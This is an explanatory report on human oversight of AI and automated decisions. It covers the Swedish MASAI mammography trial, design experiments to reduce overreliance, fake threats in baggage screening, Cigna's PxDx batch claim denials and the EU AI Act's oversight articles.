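European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Most women screened don't have cancer, so the second reader spends most of the time confirming normal results. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether software could identify which mammograms needed a second reader.

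Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. After staff took the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists.
2. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
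3. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment.
4. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious areas, but readers examined the images without the marks before turning them on.
5. The program flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
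6. Readers could refer a difficult case to two radiologists for a joint decision.

At least one radiologist read every examination, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience in breast imaging could read alone. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which went to standard reading. In the Thai eye clinics, by contrast, a rejected photograph at first meant another appointment.

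Sorting by risk works only if most of the cancers are in the group that gets extra attention. In earlier studies of the same software version, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women and 87% of them fall in the top tenth, about one in 23 women in that tenth has a cancer that screening would find, compared with about one in 1,400 of the other women. A second reader is therefore about 60 times as likely to be looking at such a cancer in the top tenth as elsewhere.

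### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening.

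| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer (by subtraction) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group found 29% more cancers with 44.2% fewer readings and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. They needed about 181 readings for each cancer they found, compared with 419 under standard reading. The trial measured the number of readings, not how long they took, so the time saved would be smaller if each AI-supported reading took longer.

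The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as fewer missed cancers, but the difference, 82 with AI and 93 without, could easily be due to chance. The data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that dropping most second readings did not make interval cancers much more common, but not that AI made them rarer.

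The AI-supported group also had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing slowly and would have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Such cancers would still raise the share found at screening, so a higher share doesn't show whether the extra detections helped patients. The types of cancer are reassuring, however. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and among cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, the lowest-grade ones did not increase. Longer follow-up could show whether finding the extra cancers earlier saves lives.

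### Who decides where the attention goes

A doctor with a full inbox decides within seconds how carefully to read each draft, and nothing on the screen shows which drafts are dangerous. In MASAI, the researchers decided before the work began that high-risk images would get a second reading. A radiologist in a hurry could still read an image badly, but could not skip that second reading. The trial also saved work openly, by removing specified readings, whereas a doctor can save time by reading drafts less carefully without anyone else seeing it.

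MASAI tested the software and the radiologists together and measured how many cancers they found and missed. Most of the field studies of drafts measured how often clinicians used the drafts, how much time they spent and how they felt about them, none of which can show whether a blood clot was missed. The Dutch hospital tested its drafts before introducing them, with six physicians over three months, but that tested the drafts more than the doctors' ability to catch errors in them.

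Part of the contrast comes from differences between the two tasks. Screening ends in one decision, whether to recall the woman, and a biopsy or a cancer registry later shows whether it was right. Patient messages cover everything from refills to chest pain, and no registry records the harm from a bad reply. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in tasks where software points out something in an image, such as breast screening and colonoscopy. It separates these from tasks where the clinician has to piece together a diagnosis from scattered information, a group that includes many patient messages.

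The two arrangements also differed in who could refuse. Swedish women could opt out of the trial, and 172 did. The researchers planned a safety analysis once 80,000 women had enrolled and could have stopped the trial if the results were bad. They set the minimum at three cancers found per 1,000 women, well below the 5.1 found with standard reading. With AI support, the figure was 6.1. Swedish regions could then decide whether to adopt the method, and many had begun adopting it by the time the final results appeared. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government funded the trial.

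A doctor can refuse an AI draft by starting a blank reply, and most of the clinicians in New York did so most of the time. But each refusal affects only one message, and the system there kept writing drafts for messages that nobody answered. When a screening programme rejects a product, the vendor can lose a contract, so it has more reason to show that people and software work well together. This contrast fits the narrower version of the incentive argument.

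To sort patient messages by risk as well, hospitals would need a score that reliably picks out the dangerous drafts. A physician reviewed 100 of the Stanford drafts and labelled 102 errors. The AI checker found 59 of them, and 75 of its 134 labels were wrong. Doctors who relaxed whenever the checker found nothing would miss many errors. A simpler rule might work better for now, such as offering drafts for refills and paperwork but not for new symptoms. Hospitals would still have to test it, since a patient may mention chest pain at the end of a refill request.

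### What the trial leaves open

MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*. Fourteen of the 16 had read screening images for more than five years. Less experienced readers might defer more to a low AI score, which they would see before looking at the image. The radiologists also knew each examination's group, so some may have read more carefully when they were the only reader.

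The MASAI trial tested several changes at once, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Radiologists in the AI-supported group had risk scores, marks on suspicious areas, an instruction to recall the riskiest 1%, and a new rule about second readers. A hospital that only reduced the number of readings, to save money, would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

Software updates raise a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the trial's version of Transpara with a newer one on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The update is probably an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and repeating a trial of this size for every version would take years.

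MASAI also can't show whether radiologists lose skill when AI assists them. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they still practised without AI about half the time. They would not get this practice in a clinic that had fully adopted the method. If AI did weaken their unaided reading during the trial, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group, making AI look better than it was. By subtraction, they found about 4.6 cancers per 1,000 women in that group in the last part of the trial, compared with 5.1 before. The later rate is based on only about 59 cancers, so chance could easily explain the drop.

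Bainbridge's argument about plant operators who get too little practice is a reason to expect some loss of skill. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would read about 2,800 for the same group of women under the new method, unless the hospital also employed fewer radiologists. Trainees would also get less practice, because until they had enough experience to read alone, they could read only the high-risk tenth of examinations. Under standard reading, they can read ordinary images too, since a colleague also reads every image.

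A screening programme could measure the effect by having radiologists read, without AI, one set of images before it adopts the software and a comparable set every year afterwards. It could also keep some sessions free of AI, as the trial did by rolling a die. Both would use some of the time the software saves, so a programme short of radiologists would be tempted to drop them.

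## Designs that make reviewers check

The Swedish screening trial gave the riskiest mammograms a second reader. Most AI products have only one reviewer, so the design has to get that person to check the AI's output carefully. Designers have tried making reviewers think before they see the AI's advice, making the advice quicker to check, and planting known errors to keep reviewers alert. Each approach takes time or money, and companies under pressure are more likely to keep some than others.

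### Thinking before seeing the answer

A forcing function is a design that makes users think or act before they can accept an AI's answer. Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in a similar way, to interrupt doctors' quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- participants answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
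- participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image
- participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it

The analysis covered 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

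| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. People who used them still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. The three versions of the forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. When the researchers also counted the choice of replacement, agreement with wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

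Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also became less willing to accept good advice. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people's accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing functions would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If it was wrong 5% of the time, they would lower overall accuracy by almost four percentage points. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that forcing functions suit tasks where accepting a bad suggestion does far more harm than rejecting a good one.

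The delay also adds up. If the 30-second wait worked as well as the average forcing function, people would wait a total of about ten minutes for each extra AI error they corrected. If the AI were wrong 2% of the time, they would wait more than two hours for each one.

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that helped them most, and their results partly supported this. Participants rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing functions and 3.78 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. This is only a correlation, and people who trust more readily may check less whatever the design.

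The conflict was clearer among the half of participants who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. For them, forcing functions reduced agreement with wrong advice from 77% to 57% but also lowered the rating from 3.75 to 3.44. In the other half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant, and the rating did not fall.

A product team guided by satisfaction scores would probably remove a forcing function. Users notice the delay on every question, including those the AI gets right, and they rarely find out when the forcing function saved them from a mistake. To measure the benefit, the team would have to include some cases with known answers and count how many wrong suggestions people accepted.

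The experiment took about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people keep thinking after a month of the same delay. Someone who must answer before seeing the AI's suggestion could enter anything to reveal it, much as the plant operators Bainbridge described wrote down readings without noticing what they were.

### Fake alerts in exam proctoring

Duolingo tested a rule with a similar purpose on people at work. The company runs an online English test that universities use for admissions. Its software flags typing that looks like copying instead of composing, and a human proctor reviews the video before deciding whether the test taker cheated.

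ZenML's *Engineering Human-AI Interaction for High-Stakes Exam Proctoring* (2026), a summary of a Duolingo talk, describes how Duolingo checked its proctors. It added fake AI alerts to old sessions that it knew were honest, then mixed those sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling them. The proctors consistently scored above 90% on routine accuracy checks but upheld half of the fake alerts.

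Duolingo then rewrote the proctors' guidelines without changing the model or the screen. In the new version, the company told proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Afterward, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts, up from 50%.

The software's false-positive rate was only 1%, but that can still produce many false accusations. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test-takers copy their answers and the software catches half of them (these three numbers are invented). It would produce 100 correct alerts and, from the 9,800 honest test-takers, 98 false ones. If proctors upheld half of the false alerts, they would wrongly accuse 49 people. Under the new guidelines, they would wrongly accuse about 28.

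The reported results cover only fake alerts, so they don't show whether proctors also started to reject more alerts about real cheating. A fair test would include both kinds of alert. Looking for independent evidence presumably takes longer, but ZenML gives no figures for the extra time or for how long the improvement lasted.

Duolingo also changed a question it asks proctors about headphones. Proctors used to answer yes or no to whether the software had detected headphones. If the object was a hearing aid, a proctor would answer "no" to protect the test-taker, even though the software had correctly spotted something that looked like headphones. The company now asks separately whether the detection was right and whether the person broke a rule, so proctors can protect the test-taker without marking a correct detection as an error.

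### Explanations that are quick to check

A good explanation can make an answer faster to check, whereas forcing functions make it slower to accept. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer. Under this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

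They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hard maze (50 by 50 squares) but not in the easy one (10 by 10). To see why, suppose someone would spend up to 100 seconds, an invented figure, to turn a wrong answer into a right one. Since the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, it is worth spending up to 20 seconds per answer on a check that catches every error.

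| Maze | Time to solve it alone | Time to follow the path | Without the path | With the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | Checks | Checks |
| Hard | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | Accepts the AI's answer | Checks |

People can check the answer to the easy maze with little effort and no help, but the path helps them check the hard one. The researchers also expected it to help in a medium maze of 25 by 25 squares, but it didn't, perhaps because that maze was not hard enough.

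Another group received the same path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They had to trace each step themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong answers as people who got no explanation. In the example, if following the directions took 60 seconds, checking would not be worth the effort.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer in the hard maze earned 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice, which an employer can influence by rewarding accuracy. Most reviewers under production pressure have the opposite incentive, because they get more credit for finishing more cases than for checking each one.

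As in the earlier office example, a more accurate AI makes checking harder to justify. If the AI in the maze example were wrong only 2% of the time, a check would be worth two seconds, so even following the highlighted path would take too long.

In the last study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand or the mazes were harder. Such explanations save users effort, which gives them a commercial advantage over forcing functions. A company could keep them for its customers' convenience and also get better checking.

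Many explanations save reviewers little effort. In earlier experiments, people often had to read a paragraph defending the AI's answer to a question about a text, or add up its calorie estimates for each ingredient in a meal. Checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. Such an explanation can still persuade people because it looks like a reason to trust the answer.

The explanations in the meal experiment had a related problem. They showed how many carbohydrates each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. These numbers supported the AI's suggestion, but the AI had overlooked an ingredient, and to notice that, people had to compare its list of ingredients with the photograph. In the 2026 experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a diagram of arguments and confidence scores even led people to open fewer of the linked sources.

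An explanation is more useful for checking if it gives people something to compare with the evidence. They can compare a highlighted path with the walls of a maze, or a quotation with the original document. The tests that some code reviewers ask authors to supply work the same way.

The maze explanations had an unusual advantage because the researchers made sure every wrong answer came with a visible fault. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. But software that can recognise an illegal move could reject the answer without a person. Companies need human reviewers mainly for errors that software can't recognise, and those are the hardest to highlight.

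Participants also practised with the AI first, learned after each maze whether their answer was right, and had no queue of work during the test. The studies therefore explain well why many explanations fail, but they can't show that a particular explanation would keep a busy reviewer checking.

### Why people miss rare errors

A better model makes fewer errors, but reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The gap was even larger in a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players missed 8% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the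 time, and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one. According to a leading account, they also stop searching sooner. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms, but they don't become much worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Professional radiologists and security officers show the same pattern as novices.

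Part of this change is rational for someone who only wants to be right as often as possible. If *p* is the share of images with a target, that person should report one only when the evidence is more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely with a target as without one. This threshold is 1 when half of the images contain a target and 99 when 1% do, so the same suspicious shape can justify a report in the first case but not in the second. An airport needs a much lower threshold, because missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

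Telling people how they did after every image can make the problem worse. Most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with road hazards and immature blood cells in which people were more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, but only if they received this feedback.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team also tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets improved only when the team inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. This also led to more false alarms. Because forcing slower answers didn't help, delays alone may not be enough, although Caruso and colleagues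 cite other work in which a forced delay did help.

### Fake threats in real bags

Airports use a related remedy called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the security screener has to report it like a real threat. The system gives screeners regular feedback on how many of these fake threats they detect.

Many countries require threat image projection, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Airports use each screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats they detect, to find people who need help. At many airports under EU rules, screeners below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

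Suppose one bag in a million contains a real bomb and the software adds a fake threat to one in 50 (both numbers are invented). Screeners then learn to expect a threat in about 2% of bags instead of almost none. But they see 20,000 fake threats for every real bomb, so the method works well only if the fakes look real.

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of the airport's images in which software had inserted a threat. The screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share of unrealistic images was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

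Screeners at the airport detected 88% of the fake threats, but they would probably detect a smaller share of real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different source and isn't directly comparable, but a high score on fake threats doesn't guarantee good detection of real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who detect more fake threats also do better on a certification test.

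Screeners could also learn to look for the flaws in the fake images instead of for weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend placing more of the threats in bags, while keeping some in trays so that screeners keep paying attention to trays. An airport could prepare complete images of bags with threats and inspect them before use. This works only where screeners can't see the real bag, since they could notice that it doesn't match the image.

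The experiments with bursts of frequent targets support the idea behind the practice, which also gives airports a record they would otherwise lack of how well screeners detect targets. It is much harder to show that the practice helps screeners catch more real bombs, because they so rarely see one.

Airports also need to keep queues short, yet they have kept using fake threats. Regulation is one likely reason, since an airport that must use them can't drop them to save time. Fake threats also add little delay. If one bag in 50 contains a fake threat and each takes an extra ten seconds to deal with, screening 1,000 bags takes 200 seconds longer. A 30-second wait before each decision would add more than eight hours for the same bags.

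Fake threats also give managers a hit rate to consider alongside queue length, so every day they can see some of the benefit of careful checking.

### Planting errors in AI output

Duolingo used fake alerts, and Anthropic used dangerous commands, to test how well people checked. A company could instead plant errors regularly and tell reviewers which ones they caught. For example, a hospital could occasionally remove the advice to seek urgent care from a draft reply, then see whether the doctor restores it.

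A fake gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but a planted fault in a medical message or a code change can take effect if the reviewer misses it. If a doctor missed a planted omission in a message, the software would have to stop the message, because otherwise the test could harm a patient. Duolingo avoided this danger by using old sessions, so its fake alerts could not affect anyone's result.

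Measuring one reviewer's performance would take a while. If a reviewer handles 40 cases an hour for eight hours a day and 2% contain a planted error, they would see 50 planted errors in about eight working days. If they caught 40, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A company could measure a whole team much faster, but it should be careful about ranking individuals on a week's results.

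Planted errors would also have to resemble the model's real ones. With a library of misspelled medicine names, doctors might learn to check spelling but still miss omitted warnings. The company would need to update the library when it changed the model, because the new model might fail differently. Planted errors might also lead reviewers to reject more correct outputs, as the extra false alarms in Wolfe's experiment suggest.

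A company with enough staff may do better to pay for a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting planted cases into breast screening did not improve detection compared with having two people read the images. Double reading is a demanding standard and uses far more staff time, so planted cases may still be useful, especially where an organisation can't afford a second reader for every case.

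### Reviewers who doubt that their work matters

Reviewers can learn from a planted error whether they are paying attention, but not whether their corrections improve anything. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months, and the tutors continued to doubt that their corrections made a difference, even after the researchers redesigned the tutors' screen.

The new screen, introduced in the ninth week, let tutors filter and share conversations, save them for later, write to students, and read comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the AI learning assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

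Tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most. They had already been exchanging anonymised conversations through private channels, and the sharing page gave them an official way to do it. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes. However, all but one rated their sense of connection to other people as unchanged or worse. The researchers suggest that sharing may have made tutors more aware of the contact they still lacked. The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, so these results are only suggestive.

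The filter could also direct tutors' attention to the wrong conversations. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far more than the tutors could read, and the filter let tutors choose the most stimulating ones, which aren't necessarily the ones with serious errors. Faas and colleagues measured how tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, so we can't tell from the study whether the filter improved oversight.

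An earlier study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), shows why reviewers want to choose what to check. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some preferred to look for borderline marks or learn where the AI was weak, while others concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Looking for borderline marks or the AI's weaknesses seems more likely to find errors, but a screen designed only to make the work pleasant could encourage reviewers to concentrate on the easy tests.

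The tutors in the field study also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. A screen can show such disagreements, but someone with authority over the system has to decide how it should behave. Until then, each tutor's feedback partly reflects personal preference, and the developers can't follow all of it.

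Tutors wanted their feedback to change the assistant continuously and visibly, but applying poor feedback immediately could have made the assistant worse for students. Duolingo faces the same problem. It uses proctors' decisions to improve its models, so their corrections have an effect, but a proctor who upholds a false alert without checking may train the model to repeat the mistake.

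## Rules that require a human: insurance claims, the EU AI Act and driver monitoring

Airports keep testing their screeners with fake threats partly because regulators require it. Most rules on human oversight are weaker, because they require a person to approve or supervise a decision without testing whether that person pays attention. US health insurers have worked under such rules for years, and the EU has written a more detailed one into its AI Act. Some newer rules and ratings for cars test whether the car detects when its driver looks away.

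### A doctor's signature on 300,000 denials

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Regulators expect this doctor, a medical director employed by the insurer, to examine the patient's records and the coverage policy before deciding. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

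Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Former employees described how it worked:

1. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared each claim with the list and flagged any mismatch.
3. The flagged claims went to a medical director in batches.
4. The director signed the batch electronically without opening the patients' files.

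"It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

PxDx is more than a decade old and much simpler than a modern AI model. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". But the medical directors had the same job as anyone who approves a system's output, and by these accounts they were rubber-stamping it.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for the two months. One director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Managers could see how fast the work went from a monthly scorecard that listed how many PxDx cases each director had handled.

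Former executives told ProPublica that an individually reviewed denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. If a proper review had cost $200 (an invented figure at the low end of that range), reviewing all the denials would have cost $3.6 million, so Cigna would have saved money only if the doctors didn't do the reviews.

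Appeals would have recovered little of the money. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if 80% of those appeals succeeded, the company would have paid back less than $100,000 of the $2.4 million. The 80% comes from a different part of Cigna's business, its Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about one in five denials of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. The chair of a congressional committee cited these figures when it opened an inquiry in 2023, ProPublica later reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean 80% of all denials were wrong.

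Cigna called the original reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings by approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it reviews these claims after treatment, so no one is denied care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argued that it stops payment for unneeded or even harmful procedures and lowers costs for everyone. Some of the denials were surely right, and the published evidence doesn't include an error rate.

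A fuller review can reach a different conclusion, as it did for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test medically necessary. The outside doctor had time to read them and no employer with a stake in the decision.

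### The case against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx complied with the plans because the company's doctors did approve or deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

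California law already allowed only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, because doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The ruling establishes that a signature may not satisfy a rule that requires a doctor's decision. It doesn't establish that Cigna broke the law, because a court assumes at this stage that the allegations are true.

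The patients had more trouble proving that PxDx had handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had sent none to three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so the judge dismissed the parts of their case that depended on PxDx. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common obstacle in such lawsuits. Patients can see that a doctor signed the denial letter, but not how the doctor reached the decision.

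By August 2026, two of the plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to request class-action status, which would allow them to represent other patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the lawsuit began. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

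### State laws after PxDx

Several states have since passed laws on AI in coverage decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires insurers' AI tools to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only group data. Only a licensed professional may deny coverage on medical grounds, and they must consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. State regulators can inspect the tools.

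Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials since September 2025. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

These laws spell out what a real review involves more fully than the older rule did, which makes it harder for an insurer to defend batch signatures. But none of the three sets a minimum review time, a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors the doctor must catch. A doctor who opens each file for ten seconds and agrees with the software could still claim to have exercised independent judgement, and a regulator would need the insurer's records to show otherwise. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most US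 workers who get insurance through their jobs.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems (providers) and on the organisations that use them (deployers). High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of education. They also include pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but not a private insurer's decisions on individual claims.

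The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. A reviewer needs much of this information, but the provider must give it to the deployer, and the reviewer may be a clerk who never sees the instructions.

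The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the overseers themselves must be able to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much (automation bias)
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
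- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 covers both roles, since it provides for an override, which suits a human in the loop, and a stop button, which suits a human on the loop. It is unusual among oversight laws in mentioning automation bias, but it requires only that people be able to remain aware of this bias, and awareness may not change what they do. In studies Bainbridge cited, even highly motivated people could not watch a quiet display for long. A specific task may be more effective, such as looking for independent evidence, which Duolingo asked its proctors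 to do.

### A checklist or an experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a company complies with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer is adequately trained, knows that people tend to overtrust AI and has a stop button. Or the auditor could observe overseers at work for a set period and count how often they detect bad outputs and correctly override them.

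The checklist takes little effort to apply, but a process like PxDx could pass much of it. Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors who, according to the company, could approve or deny each claim. An auditor could train them in automation bias and mark another item as met without making the reviews any longer.

An experiment would expose a 1.2-second review, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and Langer and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to another workplace. The company may also have to repeat the experiment after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining experiments with checklists, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. A checklist can also give a clear but wrong result, so auditors would do better to test some companies at random as well.

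Auditors could plant errors to test whether human review meets a legal standard. If the standard required reviewers to catch, say, 80% of serious errors, about 45 planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a team that meets it from one that catches only 60%. The test would also have to include correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would pass.

Langer and colleagues argue that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. Small companies, which can't afford a compliance department, would have trouble knowing whether they had done enough.

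### Later deadlines

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Lawmakers said that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that applying the rules without them would have raised companies' costs too much. This is a fair point, particularly about Article 14, because companies can't easily prepare to comply before the standards are written.

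The new dates matter more because of an exemption for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that the exemption covers every unit of a model, including those sold later. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same tool in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

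This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and leave the design unchanged. A company with a poor review screen might hesitate to rebuild it, because the improvement could count as a significant change and trigger all the other duties.

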